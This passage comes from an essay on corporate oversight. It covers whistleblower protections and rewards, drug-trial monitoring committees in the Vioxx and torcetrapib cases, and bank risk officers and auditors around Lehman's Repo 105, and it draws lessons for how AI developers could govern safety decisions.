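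A jury awarded Murray $903,300, but the Second Circuit appeals court set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). The employee must prove that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, and the employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This arrangement deliberately favours employees because the company has most of the evidence about its motives.

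Murray then lost the verdict a second time. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of three judges held that this was too broad, because the employee's report must actually help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that asks a lawyer about the risk of a suit before firing a whistleblower. The report affected the process, but it may not have been a reason for the dismissal. The ruling also meant UBS no longer had to pay $1.77 million of Murray's legal bills, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025).

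Murray (2025) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again, arguing that the appeals court's decision conflicted with those of eight other appeals courts. The Court declined on November 24, 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). Nearly fourteen years after his dismissal, Murray still had no award, although he had won at trial and in the Supreme Court.

Both laws also protect only reports about certain subjects. Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company is committing certain kinds of fraud or breaking SEC rules. A warning that a product is dangerous would not normally count unless the employee could connect it to such fraud or rule-breaking, for example false statements to investors about how the company had tested the product.

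### Whether rewards deter fraud

The SEC pays rewards only when the penalties in a case exceed $1 million. In its whistleblower programme's first ten years, the agency received more than 52,000 tips and paid 214 people over $1.1 billion, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*. That is about one paid whistleblower for every 240 tips. One of them, a Brazilian surgeon, had warned the medical-device maker Zimmer Biomet about kickbacks before going to the SEC. The surgeon received $4.5 million out of a $30 million penalty. Zuckerman Law's *Why Reporting Accounting Fraud Will Lead to Future SEC Whistleblower Awards* puts total awards since 2011 at more than $2.2 billion. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has a commercial interest in advertising such sums.

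Payouts measure the fraud that regulators caught. The greater benefit would be deterring managers from committing fraud because an employee might report it, which can't be counted directly. Heemin Lee estimated this effect in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago. Between 1987 and 2010, many states passed their own versions of the False Claims Act, some of which covered fraud against the state's pension fund. A company became exposed to such a law when a fund in that state held its shares, wherever the company was based. Lee compared companies that became exposed with others that did not, and estimated that exposure lowered the probability of accounting fraud by 7%.

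This fall is relative, so if 112 of every 1,000 large companies were committing fraud, which is close to one published estimate, a 7% reduction would leave about 104. Lee also measured fraud indirectly, using models that predict it from warning signs in a company's accounts, such as inflated sales or overstated inventory, as Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* explains. The models could therefore show a fall in fraud if managers had only learned to hide those signs better. But auditors' fees also fell by about 5% at the exposed companies, which suggests that auditors, who look at much more than the published accounts, saw less risk.

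A 2019 version that Lee wrote with Philip Berger of the University of Chicago gave a similar figure, 5% to 9%. Berger and Lee report higher estimates in describing the version published in 2022, with a fall of 11.5% under the state laws and of 12% to 22% when Dodd-Frank exposed new companies to the threat of whistleblowing. The state laws had a stronger effect where they offered whistleblowers more money. Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found significantly less reporting fraud after the programme began. But Dodd-Frank changed much else at listed companies in the same years. Lee's 7% is older but may be the safer figure, because it comes from laws that took effect at different times in different states.

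### The size and design of the reward

Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2019), in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, compare the main reward programmes. The False Claims Act and the SEC put no upper limit on a reward. Ontario's securities regulator pays 5% to 15%, up to five million Canadian dollars, and Britain's competition authority pays at most £100,000 for information about cartels. Spagnolo and Nyreröd doubt that such small sums bring anyone forward, given what whistleblowers stand to lose. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns against caps, goes further in *Assessing Whistleblower Reward Incentives and Caps* (2018), claiming that capped programmes have "universally failed".

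Some of the better evidence for generous rewards comes from health care, where fraud usually costs the government money and so qualifies for a qui tam suit. Spagnolo and Nyreröd cite a 2010 study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways besides the reward, and the sample was small, but the gap is wide. The cost of running a programme is a weaker objection to rewards. Spagnolo and Nyreröd estimate that the SEC spent at most about $2,300 on each tip and collected about $60,000 in penalties for each. Even if the SEC would have collected nine-tenths of that without whistleblowers, the remaining $6,000 would cover the cost.

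Rewards might also tempt people to invent accusations. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo write in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (2017) that this has not been a major problem in several American programmes. Delay may be a more realistic worry. In an experiment with office workers and managers, Scheetz and Wall found that those who knew about Dodd-Frank seemed more inclined to put off reporting. Interviews suggested that people were unsure whether the reward depended on the size of the fraud or of the penalty, and someone who thinks a bigger fraud brings a bigger reward has a reason to wait while it grows.

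Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng argue that very large rewards for whistleblowers can lead managers to hide defects from employees. In their mathematical model, described in the McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell an employee, who could either fix it or report it to a regulator. If the reward is moderate, the manager tells the employee, who usually fixes the defect. If the reward is very large, the employee would rather report it. The manager foresees this and keeps quiet, so the defect is neither fixed nor reported. Zheng points to Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder tightly controlled who knew about its faulty machines.

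The model contains no data, but the court rulings partly test it. If rewards under the False Claims Act had already been large enough to make managers withhold information from employees, raising them further should have reduced the number of suits, but the number rose. The finding that internal reporting held steady is less reassuring, because it covers only employees who knew enough to sue. The study would miss any employee whose manager had withheld the information.

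An AI developer could quite easily withhold information in this way. Only a handful of people may know the results of a dangerous-capability test at first, and the company has legitimate security reasons not to share them more widely. If a large reward led executives to restrict access further, fewer colleagues could check the results or argue for delaying the release.

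## Vioxx and the committees that can stop a drug trial

Large drug trials also restrict who can see early results, even within the company. Patients, their doctors and most of the company's staff do not know who is taking the new drug, because knowing could affect how they describe or treat an illness. But if the drug is killing people, someone has to notice in time to protect the remaining patients. Companies give this job to a *data monitoring committee*, a small panel of outside experts who can see the results for each treatment group.

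In December 2006, such a committee told Pfizer that more patients were dying on its heart drug torcetrapib than in the comparison group, and Pfizer stopped the trial within about a day. Seven years earlier, another committee had seen a growing number of heart attacks among patients on Merck's painkiller Vioxx and let the trial continue. Merck sold Vioxx until September 2004.

### How a monitoring committee works

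The company usually chooses and pays the monitoring committee's members. A statistician prepares *unblinded* data for them, meaning results that show which treatment each group received. The members can only advise the company and the steering committee, which leads the trial, to continue, change or stop it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can also only make recommendations, but its members are company leaders, whereas a monitoring committee's members are supposed to have no stake in the drug.

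Committee members who look at the data often enough will probably see an alarming difference at some point, even if the drug is harmless. If they treat a difference as real when chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, the risk of a false alarm is 5% with one look and about 19% with ten evenly spaced looks. Trial planners therefore write a *stopping rule*, which fixes in advance how strong the evidence must be at each look. In *ADAPT*, the cardiologist Steven Nissen (2006) describes the most common one, devised by the statisticians O'Brien and Fleming. With five looks, it requires a difference that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials at the first look, once in 800 at the second and once in 24 at the last.

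### Twenty heart attacks against four

Vioxx belonged to a new class of painkillers meant to relieve arthritis without the stomach bleeding that drugs such as ibuprofen can cause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. Merck's scientists had been discussing its possible risk to the heart since at least November 1996, according to internal documents that the Stanford rheumatologist Gurkirpal Singh described at the Senate Finance Committee hearing *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). They expected more heart attacks on Vioxx than on older painkillers, which make blood clot less easily. In early 1997, one of them warned that a trial without aspirin might show enough heart attacks to "kill the drug". Before approval, the FDA's reviewer also noticed a possible problem, as 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with one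 of 412 on a placebo. The reviewer wrote that only a larger database could settle the question.

In January 1999, Merck began a trial called VIGOR to compare stomach problems in patients taking Vioxx and patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The company gave a high dose of Vioxx to 4,047 people with rheumatoid arthritis and naproxen to 4,029 others with the disease. The Vioxx group had fewer serious stomach problems, at 2.1 per 100 patients a year compared with 4.5 in the naproxen group. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

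Both groups were taking an active drug, so either Vioxx was causing heart attacks, naproxen was preventing them, or both. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The VIGOR paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, reported a relative risk of 0.2 for heart attacks on naproxen compared with Vioxx. Readers had to invert that figure to see that heart attacks were about five times as common on Vioxx. Berman (2021) points out in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the paper gave the stomach results the other way round, as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen.

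Naproxen does temporarily reduce clotting, so Merck's explanation had some basis, but the gap was much too large for naproxen alone to explain. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the senators that Merck's scientists had estimated that aspirin prevents 25% to 30% of heart attacks. Naproxen would have to prevent 80% to account for a fivefold gap by itself. If it prevented 30% and Vioxx were harmless, there would have been about six heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, rather than 20.

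### What the VIGOR committee decided

VIGOR's five-member monitoring committee saw the gap in heart problems between the Vioxx and naproxen groups widen during the trial, according to a National Public Radio investigation summarised in Health Care Renewal's *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006). At its last meeting, in December 1999, the committee decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial. It later explained that it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing them, naproxen was preventing them, or both.

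The members also had to weigh a real benefit. By Psaty's figures, giving 1,000 patients Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year would mean about 24 fewer stomach events, eight of them severe, and about six more heart attacks. However, a patient choosing between the two drugs does not need to know why one is associated with more heart attacks. An FDA reviewer similarly concluded in February 2001 that naproxen was the better choice for the heart, whatever the mechanism.

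The committee asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible, but Merck wanted to wait. When the committee's chair, Michael Weinblatt, insisted, Merck proposed to count only the problems reported up to a month before the trial ended, and he agreed. This cutoff excluded three of the 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), wrote that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication. Without those three cases, the paper could suggest that the danger was mainly to patients who already needed aspirin for their hearts.

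Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chair. Soon after agreeing to the cutoff, while some patients were still taking their drugs, he signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days at $5,000 a day. He said that he had exercised independent judgment and that the committee had finished its work before he signed. A Merck employee attended all the committee's meetings, including its private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. A lawyer for Merck said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion. The committee might well have reached the same decision without these ties, but nobody can check that now.

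### Four more years on sale

Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, but the drug's label did not mention them until April 2002, and then only under "Precautions" rather than "Warnings". Singh blamed a system in which the FDA had to negotiate the wording with the company. Meanwhile, Merck's press releases described a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", a claim that the FDA called "simply incomprehensible" in September 2001. Merck also considered and rejected a trial designed to measure the heart risk. Singh quoted the phrase "no compelling marketing need for such a study" from a slide for senior executives. According to Psaty (2008), at least one other Vioxx trial had no monitoring committee. A later analysis found that Merck's trials had linked the drug to heart problems by December 2000, according to Medical Xpress' *Adverse heart effects of rofecoxib may have been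 identified years earlier* (2009).

Singh had given lectures that Merck sponsored. He testified that when he kept asking for fuller data from VIGOR, he was warned of serious consequences, and a Merck senior vice-president called his superiors at Stanford to complain. The threats stopped immediately after a colleague wrote to Merck's chief executive, but the company went on promoting Vioxx as before.

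Merck's directors later commissioned a 20-month investigation. Merck announced in 2006 that the investigation had found that senior management acted with integrity, though it did not endorse everything employees had done. A securities lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* said it was no surprise that the company's own counsel reached that conclusion. William Bowen, the director who led the review, said the board had mainly wanted to know whether senior people had knowingly put patients at undue risk. That question was narrow, because executives can sincerely believe a weak explanation. The directors also needed to know who had been in a position to challenge it.

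### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck began another trial, APPROVe, in February 2000 to test whether Vioxx kept bowel growths from returning. It compared 1,287 patients on Vioxx with 1,299 on a placebo. VIGOR had no placebo group because that would have left people with painful arthritis untreated.

For 18 months, patients on Vioxx and patients on a placebo had similar rates of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems. After that, the rates diverged. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, counted 46 patients with such events on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year. A placebo does not protect the heart, so such protection could not explain the difference.

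The trial's outside safety committee and its steering committee recommended stopping it. On September 27, 2004, Merck asked to meet with the FDA. It told the agency the next day that it would withdraw Vioxx, and did so on September 30. Stopping the trial spared its participants little because it was due to end in about two months, but the withdrawal mattered far more to the roughly two million people taking the drug.

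Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, credited the discovery to the agency's vigilance in requiring long-term trials. Singh called it a lucky break, because Merck had designed APPROVe to win approval for a new use of the drug. Bresalier and colleagues, some of whom worked for Merck, wrote that monitoring the heart was part of the plan from the start. Even so, a trial designed to settle the heart question could have started in 2000 with more patients, and would probably have given an answer sooner.

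### David Graham's warning at the FDA

David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, had found the same danger in medical records. He spent nearly three years working with the health-care organisation Kaiser Permanente to compare patients on Vioxx with patients on a rival drug, Celebrex. Heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths were 3.7 times as common on high doses of Vioxx and 1.5 times as common on lower doses. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than randomised trials because doctors may prescribe one drug to sicker patients, but Psaty judged the results consistent with both VIGOR and APPROVe.

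In August 2004, Graham showed his supervisors a conference poster that advised against prescribing the high dose of Vioxx. He told the Senate committee that managers pressed him to change his conclusions and threatened to stop him from presenting the work. On September 22, a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew the drug eight days later.

Kweder gave a milder account. She testified that reviewers had raised scientific questions and pointed out that the label already advised against long-term use of the high dose. By her account, Graham then revised his conclusions voluntarily and presented the poster. In both accounts, officials objected to the recommendation, but the accounts differ on whether the objections included a threat.

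The FDA responded more aggressively once Graham went public. Just before the hearing, it called him a maverick who had not followed its protocols, according to press reports the committee's chairman read out. The chairman replied that Graham's supervisor had called the study excellent. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, cites a report that the agency also contacted editors at *The Lancet*, which was reviewing his paper. In *Why PLoS Sponsored a Roundtable of Medical Whistleblowers* (2005), Graham accuses senior managers of conspiring to intimidate him before he testified. He still had his job six months after the hearing.

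Graham's main complaint was about the FDA's structure. His office could not restrict a drug itself and had to persuade the office that had approved it. He also said, in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* (Lenzer, 2005), that the safety office's senior managers came from the approving office. In November 2004, the FDA promised a new procedure for scientific disputes. A panel of staff and outside experts who had no part in the disputed decision would have 30 days to review the evidence and recommend what to do. The panel would hear the dissenting scientist, but the head of the FDA's drug centre would still decide.

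### How much evidence of harm is enough

Graham also argued that the FDA demanded too much proof of harm, because it treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. He said that most people take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%.

An incident a month after his testimony shows the risk of acting on too little evidence. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, suspended ADAPT, a trial of painkillers for preventing Alzheimer's disease, and announced that naproxen, which Merck had credited with protecting the heart, appeared to endanger it. ADAPT's monitoring committee had not asked for the suspension. NIH officials, worried by the news about Vioxx and Celebrex, had looked at the unblinded data themselves. The estimated risk on naproxen was 1.57 times that on the placebo, but the margin of error ran from 0.87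 to 2.81, so the result was compatible with no harm. A later review of 23 studies of such painkillers put naproxen's relative risk at 0.97. Nissen argues that an ordinary stopping rule would have prevented the early end and the public alarm.

Nissen's advice and Graham's are compatible. A stopping rule can require less evidence of harm than of benefit, as long as someone sets the threshold before seeing the data. The right threshold also depends on the decision, because a warning to doctors harms patients less than the loss of a useful drug does.

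### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol, and Pfizer planned to sell it with its best-selling drug, Lipitor. In the trial, 7,533 patients received both drugs and 7,534 received Lipitor with a placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). Pfizer had planned to run the trial until 2009. An independent committee hired by Pfizer reviewed the data every month, according to a newspaper article that Global Action on Aging reposted.

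By the end of November 2006, 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If the data were checked only once, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 100 trials, though monthly checks make a false alarm somewhat more likely. The medical publication Patient Care reported that the committee's analysis reached Pfizer late on Friday, December 1, while Pfizer gave the date as Saturday. By 4 p.m. on Saturday, Pfizer had told the FDA that it was suspending the trial. It also stopped all its other torcetrapib trials. Earlier that week, a Pfizer executive had told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval.

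### What an AI developer could copy

| | VIGOR | APPROVe | Torcetrapib trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group took | Naproxen | Placebo | Lipitor and placebo |
| Difference at the end | 20 heart attacks against 4 | 46 patients with clotting events against 26 | 82 deaths against 51 |
| Committee's advice | Continue and analyse the heart data | Stop | Stop |
| Drug already on sale | From May 1999 | Yes | No |
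| Company's response | Credited naproxen and kept selling | Withdrew the drug within days | Stopped all trials within about a day |

These trials differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Pfizer also had an easier decision, because it did not have to tell paying customers that its product might have harmed them. But Merck withdrew a drug with annual sales of $2.5 billion within days of APPROVe's result, so sales alone do not explain its earlier delay.

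The comparison group probably made the largest difference. VIGOR had the largest relative gap of the three, but the choice of naproxen allowed Merck to offer a harmless explanation. AI developers can often offer one too. If a model gives useful advice about a pathogen, executives can argue that a user could have found it online. The developer can test that argument by randomly assigning volunteers to use either the model or only a search engine, then comparing how well they do on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. This measures what the model enables people to do, but not how much harm they will do with it after release, since no developer can run a controlled trial of a rare catastrophe.

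Setting a rule in advance explains less of the contrast between the trials than one might expect, because APPROVe ended early even though its plan had no formal stopping rule. Rules are most useful when the evidence is open to argument. If VIGOR's plan had required the committee to recommend stopping once heart attacks on Vioxx reached three times the number on naproxen, whatever the cause, the members would not have needed to settle the dispute over naproxen first. AI developers already set similar risk thresholds, which don't require a controlled trial. The statistical part of a stopping rule is harder to copy, because nobody can calculate how often a dangerous-capability test gives a false alarm without many comparable results.

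An AI developer could set up an independent safety committee without running a trial. Pfizer paid its committee and still received unwelcome advice, so paying members for their work need not compromise their independence. The VIGOR committee's other ties to Merck are easier to avoid. A developer could appoint outside experts who own none of its stock, bar them from consulting for it for several years afterwards, and let them deliberate without employees in the room. It could also give them the raw test results at the same time as its executives. Sharing dangerous findings with a committee of five would add little security risk. Nissen thinks that if officials overruled the ADAPT committee, it should have publicly disowned the decision to stop the trial. A developer's contracts with committee members could give them the right to publicly disown decisions that overrule them.

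A developer can also promise to tell a regulator about serious findings, although only a law can make the promise binding. Such a duty makes it harder to keep a finding secret, but it may not change a release decision. The FDA had the VIGOR results for 22 months before Vioxx's label changed.

AI developers would find the length of a drug trial harder to copy than any of these arrangements. The heart risk in APPROVe became visible only after 18 months, and developers often replace a model sooner than that. A committee that sees a few weeks of tests before each release could catch a dangerous capability, but would have little chance of catching a harm that develops slowly among users unless the developer also gave it data collected after release.

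## Risk officers, directors and auditors at banks before 2008

Drug companies ask outsiders to watch a trial for danger, while large banks give a similar job to an employee, the *chief risk officer*, who estimates how much the whole bank could lose and tries to stop traders and executives from risking too much. Like the head of safety at an AI developer, the officer works for some of the people whose bets may need to be stopped. Some banks fared much worse than others in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, so researchers can study whether these officers made a difference.

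### Scoring the risk officer

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined the annual filings of 72 listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. These companies held 78% of the assets in the US banking system. The researchers scored each one for every year from 1994 to 2009 on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
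- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

They combined the six points into an index with a statistical method that sets the weights from the data, so they did not have to choose the weights themselves. Companies disclose pay only for their top five executives, so the researchers assumed that a risk officer outside that group earned slightly less than the fifth. This probably overstates the pay of the weaker officers, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

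Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so simply having one cannot explain why some banks did worse than others that year. Fewer banks gave the officer a high rank. Over the whole period, the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in about a fifth of the yearly observations of the banks. In about 70% of the observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

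The index provides little information about board access. In an earlier draft, which used a slightly different sample, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) recorded whether a bank's main management risk committee reported to the board or to the chief executive. They could not find this information for more than a quarter of the observations, so they left the item out of the main index. They included it only in an alternative index with six other items, so that index cannot isolate the effect of reporting to the board.

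Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's extreme losses by its *tail risk*, the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. The researchers advise caution about the size of these effects, partly because the links were stronger in the crisis than in other years.

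The 2010 draft reported that high-scoring banks held fewer of the riskier mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the crisis and traded fewer derivatives. In the 2012 version, neither link was statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks. This weakens the simplest explanation of how a strong risk officer helps a bank, which is that the officer keeps it out of the most dangerous markets.

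### Do cautious banks simply hire strong risk officers?

A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also give its risk officer a high rank, even if the officer prevents nothing. Some of the study's own evidence supports this explanation. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had lower scores over the following decade, and they did not strengthen their controls more than other banks did. The crisis does not seem to have changed their attitude to risk.

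The researchers therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between banks, such as a cautious culture. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was 13.2% lower. For an average bank, that would mean a fall of about 4.1% on the worst days instead of 4.7%.

But a bank's attitude can also change. After a scare, it might promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year, and the officer would appear to have caused the sale. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000. Those banks' reforms should not reflect a change in that bank's attitude. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk, both in the crisis and over 2001 to 2010.

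This test works only if the other banks' reforms affected a bank's risk solely through that bank's own controls. That is debatable, because banks of similar size often share lines of business and face similar supervision. The evidence supports Ellul and Yerramilli's modest conclusion that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole result, though they concede that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

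The study gives less support to any single reform. When the researchers split the index, banks with better-paid risk officers before the crisis had higher profits during it, while those with better board oversight had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk. But when they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither the officer's relative pay nor the board's oversight was significantly linked to tail risk. A company that copies only one item from the index, such as the risk officer's pay, can't expect the result found for all six together.

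After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required larger banks to have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer who reports directly to the chief executive and that committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* raises the possibility that banks would comply but treat the requirements as a nuisance. *Risk governance* reports significantly better performance at US banks that adopted board-level practices for deciding how much risk to accept, although banks that were already well run may be more likely to adopt such practices. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015) notes that the limited evidence suggests a bank's overall governance determines how strong its risk function is. If so, requiring banks to have a chief risk officer won't necessarily make executives listen to that officer.

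Ellul and Yerramilli also scored ten investment banks and similar firms, including Lehman Brothers, and found that the links with tail risk and share returns still held. Public filings do not show what happens when an employee reports a problem, but in Lehman's case e-mails, interview notes and minutes do.

### Fifty billion dollars off the balance sheet

Lehman, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and the court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) describes how Lehman made its debts look smaller at the end of each quarter.

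From mid-2007, investors wanted investment banks to reduce their *leverage*, the ratio of a bank's assets to its owners' capital. At a leverage of 20, a 5% fall in the value of the assets wipes out the capital. Lehman held many property assets that it could sell only at a heavy loss, so it increasingly used a transaction that its staff called Repo 105.

In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon. This is a loan, so the securities and the debt both stay on the bank's books. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and treated the extra collateral as grounds for recording a sale, which took the securities off its balance sheet. It then used the cash to pay other debts, which reduced both its reported assets and debts. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed money to buy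 the securities back.

| Quarter-end | Repo 105 total | Reported leverage | Leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

According to its auditor's working papers, Lehman usually treated a change of 0.1 in leverage as material when deciding whether to reopen its accounts. Repo 105 changed leverage by 17 to 19 times that amount. Lehman could not find an American law firm to confirm that the transactions were true sales, so it relied on a London firm's opinion under English law and routed American securities through its London subsidiary. Valukas did not decide whether the accounting broke the technical rule, but he thought a court could find the accounts misleading either way because Lehman had not disclosed what it was doing.

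Lehman had internal limits on its use of Repo 105. The total limit was $22 billion in the summer of 2006 and $25 billion by January 2008. Lehman exceeded its limit at every quarter-end from mid-2007, and in February and May 2008 it used about twice the permitted amount. It also ignored a rule meant to prevent spikes at the end of a reporting period. Like a risk threshold in an AI developer's safety framework, such a limit has no effect unless crossing it forces someone to decide what to do.

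Some senior staff objected. Martin Kelly, the financial controller, said he had warned two successive chief financial officers, Erin Callan and Ian Lowitt, that the transactions lacked substance and could harm Lehman's reputation if they became known. He recalled that both let the programme continue. Callan remembered agreeing that Kelly would check whether other banks did the same, and thought the matter had lapsed when the rival bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed. Lowitt did not remember discussing it with Kelly.

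In March 2008 Bart McDade, then head of equities, recommended a cap on Repo 105 to Lehman's executive committee. A week later he called it "another drug we r on" in an e-mail. He became president in June and authorised cutting its use to $25 billion for the next quarter. His warning led to action once he had the authority to act on it himself, but by then Lehman had closed the May quarter with $50.4 billion off its books.

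The chief risk officer was badly placed to challenge the practice. Christopher O'Meara, who held the post by May 2008, had been chief financial officer before Callan. According to an internal presentation from 2006, he and a colleague set the Repo 105 limits, although he told the examiner that he did not remember this. As risk officer, he would have had to question a programme that had grown while he ran the finance department. Valukas found enough evidence to support a legal claim that O'Meara had failed in his duty to inform the board and his superiors. A bank would score higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's index for giving such an officer high rank and pay, but the index would not capture this conflict.

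Lehman's former directors all said they had not known about Repo 105. In late 2007 and 2008, executives gave the board numerous presentations on reducing leverage but did not disclose Repo 105 in any of them.

### Matthew Lee's letter and interview

On May 16, 2008, Matthew Lee, the senior vice president responsible for Lehman's global balance sheet, sent senior managers a letter with six allegations. They included claims that Lehman had tens of billions of dollars in unsubstantiated balances, did not value its hard-to-sell assets realistically, and had some unqualified senior audit staff. The letter did not mention Repo 105.

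The warning reached the board. Thomas Cruikshank, who chaired its audit committee, made sure the outside auditor, Ernst & Young, helped Lehman's internal auditors investigate. He and other directors said they had given clear instructions to investigate every allegation Lee made, including any that came up later, and to report back.

On June 12, two Ernst & Young partners, William Schlich and Hillary Hansen, interviewed Lee. Hansen recalled that he "rattled off" further concerns, including Repo 105. Her notes record that Lehman had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter and brought it back days later, a figure that was almost exactly right.

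The partners then asked Gerard Reilly, a Lehman executive who worked on the balance sheet, about Lee's concerns. According to Schlich, Reilly said he did not know of any $50 billion. Reilly had sent executives a document in March that put Repo 105 at $49.1 billion, and on June 17 he sent Lowitt another that gave $50.3 billion for the May quarter. He died before the examiner reported, so only the auditors' account of the conversation survives. Ernst & Young did not follow up on his denial.

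Schlich took part in an update to the audit committee on June 13, the day after the interview, but did not mention the $50 billion. He did not mention it on July 8 either, when the committee reviewed the quarterly accounts. Two days later, Ernst & Young signed a report stating that the firm knew of no material changes the accounts needed.

The committee heard the results of the investigation on July 22. The agenda in Lehman Brothers' *Audit Committee Meeting* (2008) set aside ten of the meeting's 75 minutes for Lee's letter. The head of internal audit reported that the investigation had found no material issues. Ernst & Young had not told her about Repo 105, and its partners at the meeting again did not mention it.

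Lehman had a functioning board committee that had asked for this information, and a partner at its auditor had written it down. The allegations in Lee's letter reached the directors because he had put them in writing before the investigation began, but the one he made aloud would reach them only if two auditors passed it on.

Lee lost his job after raising concerns, according to a headline in Accountancy Age's *Lehmans Special Report*. The timing does not prove retaliation. His letter concerned the accuracy of a listed company's accounts, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act probably protected it.

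It is unclear what the directors would have done with the information. One of them, Christopher Gent, told Valukas that such a volume needed further investigation. Another, Henry Kaufman, did not think $50 billion was significant, even if it changed leverage by two points. Disclosure would not have removed Lehman's bad property assets and might have hastened its collapse. But the committee could have questioned the quarterly accounts before Lehman published them on July 10, and investors would then have had a more accurate picture of its debts.

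### Ernst & Young's defence

Ernst & Young defended its last audit of Lehman, for the year to November 30, 2007. In a statement quoted in Accountancy Age's *E&Y “negligent” in Lehman audits, report claims*, it said Lehman had presented that year's accounts fairly under US accounting principles.

Schlich told the examiner that Ernst & Young had known about Repo 105 for years and was comfortable with Lehman's written accounting policy. He called the firm's review of the policy theoretical, because it considered whether the policy fitted the accounting rule and not how Lehman used it. In his view, the audit did not require Ernst & Young to look at the volume or timing of the transactions. He did not remember Lee mentioning Repo 105, but he did not dispute that Hansen's notes were authentic.

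This is a reasonable defence of the technical accounting advice, but a weak defence of what happened in June and July 2008. The 2007 audit came before Lee's letter. Ernst & Young only reviewed the quarterly accounts, which is less thorough than an audit, but the standards for a review required it to ask managers about significant transactions in the last days of the quarter. Schlich eventually acknowledged that volume is a factor in judging a balance sheet. Ernst & Young twice declined the examiner's invitation to explain the transactions' business purpose.

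Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence for Lehman to bring claims of professional negligence against Ernst & Young, partly because the firm had not told the audit committee about Lee's allegation. An auditing expert he consulted agreed, even after learning what Ernst & Young's lawyers had argued. Valukas was assessing whether a case was worth bringing, and a court could have decided it either way.

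### Who pays the auditor and whom it must tell

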